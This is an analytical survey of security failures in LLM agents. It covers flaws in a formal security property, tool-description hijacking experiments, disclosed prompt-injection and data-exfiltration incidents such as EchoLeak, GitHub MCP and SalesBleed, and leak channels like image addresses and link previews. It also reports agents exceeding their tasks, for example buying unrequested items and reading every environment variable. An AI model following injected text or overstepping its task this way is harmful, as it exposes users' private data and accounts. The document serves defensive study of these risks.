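Source authorization concerns who gave the instructions for an action. The function $I$ identifies the inputs that acted as instructions, and $L$ traces each input to its sources. Those sources should belong to $S_{\mathrm{auth},t}$, the users and system processes that are authenticated at that moment. For data isolation, $L$ instead traces the data in the tool call, and every source of that data must have permission to reach the call's destination. The set $R$ contains these permissions as pairs $(s,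 s')$, meaning that $s$ may access or influence $s'$.

Together, the properties give the following formula. Siu and colleagues use $x$ for both the instructions and the data in the call, so $y$ stands for the data here. $X$ is the set of inputs that $I$ returns, and $S'$ is the set of destinations.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{secure}(a_t, C_t) \iff\ & o_0 \in O \ \land\ H_{Tr}(\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(task alignment)}\\
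\land\ & H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(action alignment)}\\
\land\ & \forall x \in X,\ \forall s \in L(x):\ s \in S_{\mathrm{auth},t}\ \lor\ H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(source authorization)}\\
\land\ & \forall s \in L(y),\ \forall s' \in S':\ (s, s') \in R && \text{(data isolation)}
\end{aligned}
$$

When the office assistant emails the confidential file to the stranger, the formula correctly rejects the action. Sending a file doesn't serve a request for a summary, so $H_a = 0$. Also, $R$ contains no pair that allows the file's contents to be sent to the stranger's address.

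### Where the formula fails

The source-authorization line does no work. The line above it already requires $H_a = 1$, and whenever $H_a = 1$, the "or" is true for every source. If $H_a = 0$, the action has already failed. Writing $A$ for "the action is aligned" and $S$ for "the source is authenticated", this is the absorption law of elementary logic:

$$A \land (S \lor A) \equiv A$$

Deleting the line would never change a verdict. Yet Siu and colleagues write that each property is "individually necessary" and that "No strict subset suffices." They later say, more weakly, that a property is necessary because violations of it lead to known breaches. That may be true of the idea of source authorization, but the formula doesn't capture it.

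The defect is harmless in the usual examples of indirect injection, because the attacker wants an action unrelated to the user's task, and that action fails action alignment. The defect matters when outside text shapes an action that does serve the task. Siu and colleagues give an example in which a user tells the cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the assistant uses whichever of the user's payment methods the text on the recipe website specifies. They say that task alignment and action alignment both hold, but that the action is still a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. But with $H_a = 1$, the source-authorization line does not count the action as a violation.

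Before combining the properties, Siu and colleagues define source authorization more strictly, so that any instruction from an unauthenticated source violates it. That version flags the payment method, but it also forbids the assistant from baking at the temperature in the recipe, so they added the "or" to permit the baking. In both cases the source is unauthenticated and the action is aligned, so no rule based only on those two facts can permit one and forbid the other.

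Data isolation, another line of the formula, might also catch the payment case. The choice of card came from the website, and $R$ may contain no permission for the website to influence a payment. But the website legitimately influences the order, because the ingredients come from its recipe, so the permissions would have to treat the list of ingredients and the choice of card as separate destinations, even though both may be arguments of the same purchase. Siu and colleagues don't divide tool calls this finely, and they present the case as a failure of source authorization.

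Another option is to make $H_a$ stricter, so that using the website's choice of card no longer counts as serving the task. But $H_a$ receives only the action, the earlier steps and the objective, not the output of $I$, which identifies causes. If the assistant would have chosen the same card anyway because it is the user's default, the action and the visible history could be identical to those in the attack, with only the cause differing.

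A repair therefore needs information about which decisions the user left to whom. Let $k$ stand for one decision within an action, such as the choice of tool, the recipient or the payment method. Let $I_k$ be the inputs that determined that decision, and let $D$ be the set of pairs $(s, k)$ for which a principal has allowed source $s$ to make decision $k$. The source-authorization line could then become

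$$\forall k,\ \forall x \in I_k,\ \forall s \in L(x):\quad s \in S_{\mathrm{auth},t}\ \lor\ (s, k) \in D.$$

The user asked the assistant to follow the recipe, so the recipe website may set the oven temperature, but it may not choose the card. An action can fail this test even if it passes every other one. The test also matches the definition of unauthorized tool execution, which covers individual arguments.

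Filling in $D$ would be difficult because people who ask for ingredients rarely list the decisions they are keeping for themselves. Something would have to infer those decisions from a short request, and if a language model does this while reading the website, the website's text may influence what it infers. Some requests also delegate a great deal. A user who tells the assistant to do whatever an email asks lets the sender make many decisions, perhaps without having read the email.

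The function $I$ is also a problem, even in the original formula, because a tool call doesn't record what caused it. Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that inputs can influence an action to varying degrees. Attributing each argument separately would be even harder.

The formula also omits the operator's rules. In the earlier example of a customer who asks a service agent for secret pricing information, the objective is permissible in principle, each step serves it, and the customer is authenticated. Only data isolation could block the answer, and only if the permissions covered pricing data. Data isolation couldn't enforce a limit on refund size, for example, because granting a refund doesn't reveal anything secret. When Siu and colleagues define direct prompt injection, they compare the agent's steps with a separate objective taken from the developer's instructions, but the combined formula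 omits this comparison. Adding it would make it possible to detect policy bypass, but the test would have to include the next action, because $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ ends just before it.

Some leaks also develop over several steps. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a code repository and later make the repository public. Siu and colleagues note that each action may serve its task while the sequence exposes the file, and that their checks don't model how such changes accumulate. Under the definition used here, this is data exfiltration if someone without permission obtains the contents through the agent's actions, whichever step caused the leak.

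Siu and colleagues describe the four properties as a way to organize known attacks, drawn from 87 papers, and say they can't prove that the properties are sufficient. The scheme is most useful as a list of what a checker would need to know. It needs at least the two additions above before a developer could implement it as a test.

### Failures without an attacker

None of the three definitions includes an attacker, and agents can fail in all three ways without one. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, the cooking assistant reads a recipe that recommends a brand of pan, and adds a skillet to the shopping cart. The recipe's author was only giving advice, and the agent expanded its own task. The purchase is still unauthorized tool execution, because the user ordered only ingredients. In a further example, the assistant remembers one user's grocery budget and mentions it to a different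 user in a later session, a leak that neither user sought. In the brochure case, the email about an exception might come from a colleague who misremembered the company's policy.

The published lists differ on whether to include failures without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use. MITRE describes every tactic as something an adversary is trying to do. OWASP's agentic list includes failures without an attacker, both under tool misuse and in an entry for "rogue agents". Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate rogue agents with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Siu and colleagues also cover agents that pursue their own goals, and classify this as a violation of source authorization because the agent has no authority to set its own objectives.

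A tampered tool can cause harm even when the agent behaves correctly. Siu and colleagues describe a shopping agent that calls an ordering tool with the correct arguments, but the tool sends the goods to an attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. This isn't unauthorized tool execution, because the user requested the call. If the tool also copies the delivery details to its author without permission, the agent has helped to exfiltrate data without making any mistake it could have detected.

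The presence of an attacker changes what a failure rate means. An agent that wrongly emails a file in one of every thousand tasks may be tolerable if the errors are random and most files are harmless. But an attacker can target the most valuable file and send a thousand emails to get it. Whether there is an attacker also affects which defenses can help. A filter that looks for hostile text can't prevent the skillet purchase, because the recipe contained none, while a spending limit applies whatever the reason for the purchase. A confused deputy, in the sense used here, needs a less privileged party who misleads it, so the term doesn't cover some of these accidents.

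## How does an agent come to use a tool without authorization?

Unauthorized tool execution caused by an attacker usually takes four steps. First, an outsider's text enters the agent's context. The model, influenced by that text, then emits a tool call. Next, the software around the model checks whether the agent may make the call. Finally, the software runs the call, which changes something in a mailbox, a file system or a bank account.

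The tool call in an attack normally passes the check, even when the check works as its programmers intended. The check still seems like the natural place to stop the attack because it is ordinary code that runs just before any harm.

### What the check tests

Suppose the office assistant's model has emitted the call that emails a confidential file to the stranger. The software could apply any of these checks before running it:

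| Check | What it tests | Result for the stranger's file |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the company gave the assistant this tool | Passes |
| Argument format | Whether the address and attachment are valid | Passes |
| Account permissions | Whether the user's account may open the file and send mail | Passes |
| User approval | Whether the user agrees to the call | Depends on what the user sees and reads |
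| Comparison with the request | Whether the call serves what the user asked for | Fails, if the comparison is accurate |

The checks on the tool list, the format and the account all test whether the assistant is permitted to make the call. The assistant is allowed to send mail because users often want it to, and it keeps that permission when the instruction to send something comes from a stranger. To reject the call, the software would need a record of whose instruction the assistant is following, and a tool call has no field for that.

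*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classes this as a form of privilege escalation because someone who can only write text gets to use permissions they don't have. The survey recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and having the surrounding software validate its output before running it. Some frameworks have failed to do this, and the survey cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 frameworks that let an attacker run code. But validation mostly catches malformed or obviously dangerous calls, so it can miss an unauthorized call that looks ordinary, such as one that sends an email with an attachment.

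An approval box takes the user's wishes into account, but people tire of approving things. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) raises this problem with one system that relies on such prompts. A user who has approved twenty harmless emails may not read the address on the next one.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that checks each action the company's browser agent is about to take and blocks any that doesn't match the user's original request. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for draft replies to some emails, and one of them contains hidden instructions to forward the user's other mail to an attacker. Claude may have permission to forward mail, but forwarding doesn't match a request for drafts. The classifier implements the test that Siu and colleagues call action alignment. Like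 that test, it can miss cases in which an outsider chose only a detail of the action.

### Three forms of the failure

In both the emailed file and the stray calendar entry, the agent used a tool that the task did not need. This form of unauthorized use is the easiest to recognize because the tool looks unrelated to the request.

An unauthorized call is harder to recognize when it uses the right tool with an argument chosen by an outsider. In one of Li and colleagues' test runs, an agent that should have looked up Netflix's share price looked up Nike's, because a malicious tool had supplied the wrong ticker symbol. Software that compared only the tool's name with the user's request would find nothing wrong, and a person reviewing the call would have to notice that one valid ticker symbol had replaced another. A trading agent that relied on the answer could place a costly order.

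An agent can also make a sequence of permitted calls whose combined effect nobody authorized. In Siu and colleagues' code repository example, earlier calls copy a sensitive file into the repository, and a later call to publish the repository would expose it. The software would need a record of what the earlier calls had copied to detect this.

The boundaries between these forms depend on how a developer divides the tools. If a company replaced its general email tool with separate tools for internal and external email, an agent that wrongly sent a report to an outside address would be calling an unneeded tool instead of passing a wrong argument. The mistake would be easier to detect, although the email would be the same.

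### Where the outsider's text enters

Attackers can most easily reach an agent through the content it retrieves, such as emails, web pages and documents. Dehghantanha notes that they need only a way to supply input or publish something the agent might read. Such text normally stops influencing the agent when the session ends. But many organizations copy documents into a searchable collection for their agents, and text planted there can go unnoticed until someone asks a question that leads an agent to retrieve it.

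Tools are an entry point too, even before they run. Li and colleagues divide a tool into a name, a description of when and how to use it, a definition of its arguments, and the code that does the work. The code stays with the software, while the model receives the rest as text and uses it to decide which tool to call. They write one round of tool use as

$$T_i = \mathrm{select}(S_i, D), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{exec}(T_i, S_i).$$

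Here $S_i$ is the agent's context at step $i$, $D$ is the set of descriptions of all available tools, $T_i$ is the tool or tools the model selects, and $s_i$ is their output, which is added to the context. Since $D$ includes descriptions of tools the agent never runs, the author of one tool can affect how the agent uses the others.

Developers seldom write all of an agent's tools themselves. Volunteers contribute many tools to public repositories, and the documentation of LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, recommends importing whole sets of tools rather than picking them one by one. Li and colleagues found no standard procedure for vetting tool descriptions. Reviewers also can't treat commanding phrases such as "YOU MUST" as a sign of malice, because popular, harmless tools use them too.

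A tool's description can also change after a developer has approved it. Frameworks let a tool fetch its description from its provider's server when the agent starts, which honest providers use to keep large sets of tools up to date. The model may therefore receive a different description from the one the developer read. Approval at installation covers only the wording at that time, unless the software compares later versions with it.

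When an agent has stored memory, an attack can take effect in a later session. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, introducing OWASP's list for agents, write that memory poisoning has changed agents' behavior "long after the initial interaction", and mention an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. If an agent saves a note based on a hostile document in March and acts on it in May, an investigator who looks only at the May session will see the agent following its own note, but not the document that led to it.

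Messages from other agents are another entry point. When one agent delegates part of a job to another, the receiving agent may have no reliable way to tell who sent the message or whose request lies behind it. Dehghantanha lists open communication channels and weak authentication as the usual preconditions for such attacks, and warns that one compromised agent can affect the next. There is less public evidence for this entry point than for memory. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident for six of the ten entries on OWASP's list, including memory poisoning, but none for spoofed messages between agents.

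### How one tool can redirect the others

Li and colleagues measured how much a single malicious tool can change an agent's control flow, the order in which the agent runs its tools. They assumed the attacker had already added such a tool to the agent's collection, and they built an automatic analyzer to find which legitimate tools the malicious tool could interfere with.

Between October 2024 and March 2025 they collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and a similar framework, Llama-Index. Some required a paid account or an elaborate setup, such as a working online store, so the analyzer ran only 66 of them, 37 from LangChain and 29 from Llama-Index.

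For each legitimate tool, the analyzer generated malicious companion tools and gave an agent five different tasks that called for the legitimate tool. It tested separately whether the agent would run a companion just before the legitimate tool and just after it. If a companion failed in most of the five rounds, the analyzer could revise it and try again. Li and colleagues counted a legitimate tool as hijacked if the agent ran a companion in the intended position in at least one round.

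By this measure the analyzer hijacked 50 of the 66 tools, about three quarters, including 27 from LangChain and 23 from Llama-Index. In further tests, companions obtained data from 48 of the 50 and corrupted the input or results of 45. The paper's introduction gives these last two results as 72% and 68% of the hijacked tools, but those are percentages of all 66 tools. The figures for the hijacked tools are 96% and 90%.

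The standard was only one success in five rounds, but the companions usually did much better. In both frameworks, the median success rate among hijacked tools was 100% when the companion was meant to run first. When it was meant to run afterward, the median was 60% for LangChain and 80% for Llama-Index.

Li and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on how many tools attackers could exploit. That is reasonable for the 66 tools they ran, because a person might succeed where the analyzer failed. Extending the percentages to all 281 tools is less safe, because the 66 were free and simple to set up and so aren't a random sample. The experiments also relied on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Every test began with a malicious tool already installed, so the study gives no estimate of how often that happens to real agents.

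Li and colleagues repeated the tests on 10 of the hijacked tools with each of four existing defenses, and none was clearly effective. They explain that such defenses mainly detect instructions or outputs that are unrelated to the task. The companions' outputs were related to the task, or appeared to be, so the agent could finish it while using a tool it didn't need.

The 50 tools worked as their developers intended, although the paper describes them as vulnerable, which suggests a defect in their code. Hostile text misled the model, which chose the companion after reading its description. The software's permission check then allowed the companion to run because it was on the list of installed tools.

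### Three flaws in products

Attacks on agents do not always involve tricking the model, though reports often give the impression that they do. Three flaws in well-known AI products, made public in July 2025 and July 2026, were in ordinary software that failed before the model had any decision to make.

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token used to build the extension had broader permissions than it should have. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person who took responsibility said they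 made their first submission on July 13, and dates the public release to July 17.

The added code contained an instruction for the AI agent. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, describes the instruction as an attempt to delete users' files and cloud resources. The attacker therefore tried to use the agent's access to each programmer's computer and cloud account, but failed. Tenable's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217*, states that the code ran when the extension started but that a syntax error made its call to the agent fail. AWS reports that the error prevented any changes to customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and the affected version, and released version 1.85.0.

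In the Amazon Q incident, the planted instruction never reached a model, so no model was deceived. The attacker misused only the build system's permission to change the repository. Sotiropoulos and colleagues still cite the incident as their example of tool misuse, in which agents "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs." The instruction might have led to that if the code had worked.

Later flaws in the same product show that the distinction matters for repairs. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), published that October, AWS acknowledges that a malicious file could steer the assistant through prompt injection and that some commands could run without a person confirming them. In that case, the model did act on hostile text. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a different problem: if a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the software could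 run commands from the project's configuration files. Training a model to resist hostile text might help with the October flaw, but it would not stop the software from automatically running commands in a configuration file.

Claude for Chrome is a browser agent that works in a browser where the user is already logged in to other services. It came with nine built-in tasks that a user could start with a click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the extension never checked whether the click was real, so another browser extension could start a task by forging one. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, a Google document or the calendar, so a forged click could misuse Claude's access to those accounts.

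By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran without the user's approval. The security firm Manifold Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on May 21, 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) found it still unpatched in the current version as of July 14. Anthropic had closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report about a flaw called ClaudeBleed. The firm that found ClaudeBleed had described it as a confused deputy problem.

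Anthropic had responded to ClaudeBleed by limiting outside callers to the built-in tasks. This was an improvement, since callers could no longer give Claude their own instructions. But according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the restriction did not change who could request those tasks.

TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) reports that Manifold Security reproduced the forged-click flaw with three different Claude models, so the choice of model made no difference. The firm classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, but that label fits poorly because the attacker contributed no text. Anthropic had written the instructions for each task, and the model would have been right to follow them if the user had really clicked. The attacker forged the click, and the extension accepted it as the user's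 request before the model was involved. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request can't prevent this by itself, since it depends on the request being genuine.

In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw related to the one in the Chrome extension. It was in Claude Dispatch, a feature Anthropic is retiring, and let a browser extension command an agent with much wider access to a computer.

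The ChatGPT case involved OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which let employees build agents that use company applications. The tool for building them accepted instructions contained in a web address. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) reports that if an employee opened a link prepared by an attacker, the tool could create and start a new agent without asking for confirmation. The new agent had access to the applications the employee had already connected, such as email and cloud storage, and took further instructions from the attacker. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, ran a dozen test scenarios, including ones in which the agent stole files and impersonated the employee. Zenity told OpenAI about the flaw on June 4, and OpenAI fixed it within four days by removing the part of the address that carried the instructions. Zenity made the flaw public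 on July 23.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which a sequence of calls caused harm. An employee is allowed to create an agent, connect it to email, switch off its approval prompts and publish it, so each step could pass a check on that employee's permissions. But the employee had not ordered any of these steps, so each one was unauthorized. Together they gave an outsider lasting use of the employee's access, which no single step would have done.

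In this case, the model followed the attacker's text against the employee's wishes, so the attack meets the definition of prompt injection. But the link put that text where the employee's instructions normally go. A model that gave every role label the right weight could still have built the agent, because the software presented an outsider's words as the user's. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that Zenity regards the flaw as a descendant of cross-site request forgery.

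## How does private data leave through an agent?

An agent leaks private data when the model copies it from the context into its output and software delivers that output to the wrong recipient. The data enters the context from a mailbox, a file store or the user's own request. The agent is normally allowed to read this data, so the failure is in the delivery.

In the office assistant's company, each salary sheet has an access list, which the file server checks whenever someone opens the sheet. When the assistant opens a sheet for a user on the list, the figures enter the model's context without the access list. There they are ordinary text, alongside the stranger's email, and the model can put them in a summary for the user or in a message to anyone. Keeping a program from passing on data it is allowed to read is called the confinement problem, and it is much older than LLMs.

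### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and a way to communicate externally. The office assistant has all three, because its mail reader gives it access to private emails and exposes it to messages from strangers, and its mail sender lets it send data out.

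The trifecta is useful because a user can check what an agent can reach without predicting how a model will react to a cleverly worded email. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta.

He also lists 17 cases in which researchers demonstrated such thefts, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took, so the model might still obey an attacker but could not send the data out. A vendor can do this when it controls the whole product, but neither company can when a user connects one company's mail tool to another's web tool.

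The trifecta implies that an attacker can steal data when all three features are present, but it leaves open whether data can leak when one is missing.

### Leaks without an attacker

In November 2026, Udinmwen reported in *'I leaked secrets'* that an AI coding assistant had leaked live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant couldn't find a configuration file, so, without any hostile instruction, it read all of the computer's variables, which are named settings where developers often keep passwords. It repeated this kind of broad read across ten sessions.

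The assistant admitted the leak, but a model's account of its own behavior is generated text like its other output and may be wrong. A log of what it read and where its output went would be better evidence, and would also show whether the incident was data exfiltration as defined here. If the passwords appeared only in a session with a developer entitled to see them, they reached nobody new, but they may have reached others if colleagues or an outside company could open the transcript.

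In a September 2026 case, coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organizations to public GitHub repositories, according to Markovic's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). Some showed billing records. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) credits Glow with the discovery and says the exposure happened during AI-assisted code reviews.

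Secrets leaked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with little involvement from the model. When a developer approved a command and chose not to be asked again, the program saved the command, which often contained a password, in a settings file in the project folder. Many developers then published the folder. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found the exposed secrets. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories, according to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026). Another firm, GitGuardian, found 31,088, of which 5,343 still worked.

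In 263 repositories, the agent or its automated workflow had committed the secrets, recording them in the project's history. These are the clearest examples of information moving through an agent. In the other repositories, the software set up the leak, but someone or something else committed the secrets. Anthropic's documentation advised developers to keep the file containing them out of shared code, but the software did not automatically exclude it from the repository.

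*Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that in testing, an assistant called Muse disclosed strangers' bank balances in an ordinary reply during a chat about fishing.

Of Willison's three features, private data is necessary for any leak. Untrusted content is necessary for theft by an outsider but not for an accidental leak, so shutting it out does not prevent accidents. External communication is necessary only in the sense that the information has to reach somebody, who may be the agent's own user. Closing every outgoing channel would prevent both theft and accidents, but the developer first has to find them all.

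### Outgoing channels

An agent can send private data out in a message, and the office assistant's list of tools would make this channel obvious. Requesting a web page also sends information. A web address can contain text, such as the search terms in the address of a search results page, and whoever runs the server can record every address requested. An agent that can only read web pages can therefore still leak private data by including it in an address it requests.

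An agent's reply can also leak data when it is displayed, even if the agent makes no request itself. If the reply includes an image stored on another server, the user's browser fetches the image to show it, and the server receives the address, including any private data in it. Some chat programs also fetch any link in a message to build a preview. Zenity traces this use of images to researcher Johann Rehberger's demonstration against a Bing agent on June 18, 2023, and notes that it was still relevant more than two years later. A developer who reviews only the agent's own tools will miss this channel, because the browser or chat program sends the data.

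Agents can also leak by writing to a place that other people can read, as the coding agents did with the screenshots.

### Three disclosed attacks

The best-documented attacks differ most in where the data left and in what a vendor could do about it.

| | EchoLeak (2025) | GitHub MCP (2025) | SalesBleed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Any agent using GitHub's connector | Salesforce Agentforce |
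| Entry point | An email | A public bug report | A public web form |
| Private source | Mail, files and chats | Private code repositories | Customer records |
| Outgoing channel | A displayed image | A public proposal to change code | A displayed image or a link preview |
| What the user did | Asked Copilot a question | Asked about bug reports; had approved the tool calls, singly or in advance | Asked the agent to process a record |
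| Fix | Microsoft repaired the service | Limits on what an agent may combine | Salesforce repaired its address filter and added confirmations |

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but the mail it retrieves includes messages from outsiders. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written for the laboratory that found the flaw, explains that an attacker only had to send an email. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer an employee's question, the model followed the instructions in it and put private information into an image's address. Anything in the model's context could leak, including the earlier conversation and retrieved documents.

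"Zero-click" means the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still required the victim to ask Copilot something that brought up the email. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, also call the attack unauthenticated because the attacker needed no account at the company. SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, required one click, according to Underhill (2026) in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

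Microsoft used a classifier to look for injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of permitted sites from which the browser could load images. EchoLeak got past all three defenses. The list included Microsoft's own services, one of which would forward requests to an outside server.

Aim Labs, Ravia's laboratory, reported the flaw in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May. Customers did not need to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

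The repair left Copilot's other channels open. On December 3, 2026, the same laboratory, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data left through an image's address, a link to a saved file, or code. A documented block on outgoing traffic from a sandbox, an isolated place for running code, failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers know of no real attacks. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

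GitHub's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server lets an agent work in a user's GitHub account. MCP is a standard way to connect AI models to tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent using Claude 4 Opus and an account set up for the purpose. The researchers posted a hostile bug report on the account's public repository and then, acting as the user, asked the agent to look at the open reports. The agent read the account's private repositories and published some of what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to the code that anyone could view. The published details included the fictional user's salary and plans to move to South America.

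By default, the agent's software asked the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The GitHub MCP server had no bug. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private repositories because it worked through the user's account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by patching the server.

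Invariant Labs, which sells protective software for agents, suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also block every legitimate task that spans two repositories. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a narrower control. Its hosted connector now scans tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, and blocks any call that contains one. GitHub warns that this won't stop leaks of other data, so a salary or a plan to emigrate would still get through.

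SalesBleed affected Agentforce, Salesforce's agents for managing customer relationships. Companies using Salesforce can put a form for prospective customers on their website, and the answers go straight into their records. Zenity's researchers showed that an outsider could plant instructions for the agent in those answers. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the agent would then look up company names and deal sizes and send them out, bypassing a control meant to block untrusted addresses. The researchers say an attacker could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach.

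The hostile record stayed in the database, so every later request about it could trigger the attack again. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, adds that Agentforce could tell the employee it had blocked the content even though the data had already left. Data could also leave through Slack, a workplace chat program, when it fetched a link to build a preview. A related flaw let the agent post in Slack discussions without confirmation and without clearly showing who had prompted the message, so an outsider could use it to send staff deceptive messages.

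Zenity reported the problems on June 1, 2026. Poireault reports that the address filter was fixed on August 18, and Antipov reports that Zenity had confirmed fixes for the whole chain by September 21. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default.

After the ForcedLeak flaw in 2025, Salesforce stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses, as TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) records an April 2026 disclosure that public forms had again given attackers a way into Agentforce, and into Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Restricting where an agent can send data is a sensible first repair, but these cases suggest that vendors often have to do it more than once.

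### Private details in tool arguments

Data can also leak inside a tool call that the user did want. An agent that arranges a delivery has to supply the customer's address, but it may fill in other details that happen to be in its context. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested how often models do this against an explicit rule. They define a violation as follows:

$$\mathrm{Violation}(d,s,p,r,f) \iff \mathrm{present}(d,\mathrm{context}) \land \mathrm{generated}(d,f) \land \lnot\,\mathrm{allow}(s,d,p,r,f)$$

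Here $d$ is a piece of data, $s$ its source, $p$ the purpose of the task, $r$ the destination of the call, and $f$ the argument in which the data appears. Siu and colleagues' test for data isolation considers only sources and destinations. Adding the purpose makes it possible, for example, to let an agent use a customer's occupation to route a support request but not to choose an advertisement.

In each test session, a model received an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and was asked to draft a product offer as a tool call. The call had slots for these four details, but the model was not supposed to send them. Two DeepSeek and three Claude models each went through 24 sessions, one for each combination of four versions of the privacy rule and six levels of pressure. At the lowest level, the only pressure came from the empty slots. At higher levels, a memo of the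 kind an outsider might plant described the details as required, with growing insistence.

At least one detail appeared in the call in 60 of the 120 sessions. Models that copied anything usually copied most of it, on average 3.25 of the four details. In the 90 sessions with a visible privacy rule, 40 leaked, or 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 55%. Stricter rules seemed to help, but the totals hide a sharp difference between the two companies' models:

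| Privacy rule the model saw | All models | DeepSeek models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send these four details without authorization | 14 of 30 | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send them for this purpose, whatever a memo says | 8 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

The whole improvement came from the DeepSeek models. The Claude models leaked about as often under the strictest rule as with no rule, so a developer who has tested the rule on one company's model cannot assume it will work on another's.

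Each model was tested only once on each combination of rule and pressure, which is not enough to rank the models. The leak count also makes Claude Haiku 4.5, the model with the fewest leaks, look better than it should. The researchers' software could extract a tool call from only 14 of the model's 24 responses, and the other ten count as sessions without a leak. Its five leaks are 21% of all its sessions but 36% of the 14 usable ones.

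Dong and colleagues' results don't show how much the memo, which they present as an attack, contributed to the leaks. They report leaks by privacy rule, not by level of pressure, and a model that fills in every empty slot would leak without any memo. The model also received the rule, the personal details and the memo in a single prompt, so the memo lacked the separate role marker that a tool result would normally have.

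A separate experiment tested whether private data can leak less visibly, by changing another argument without appearing in it. In 60 calls by the DeepSeek models, changing the person's income never changed the class of product offered, so the problem for these models on this task was copying private data directly into arguments.

Dong and colleagues showed that models will write forbidden details into a call, but their software saved each proposed call without running it, so no data left the researchers' computer. They therefore distinguish a forbidden call from an executed disclosure. A real application might have removed the extra details or asked the user about them. Because the study used invented people and a single task, it can't show how often real customers' details reach companies that shouldn't have them.

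### Leaks behind a harmless answer

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) let the agent's requests reach a server they controlled. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and had a made-up secret in its context. In every run, the user asked it to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to that server. The team varied where on the page the instruction appeared, whether the agent reached the page directly, and whether the secret was to be sent whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

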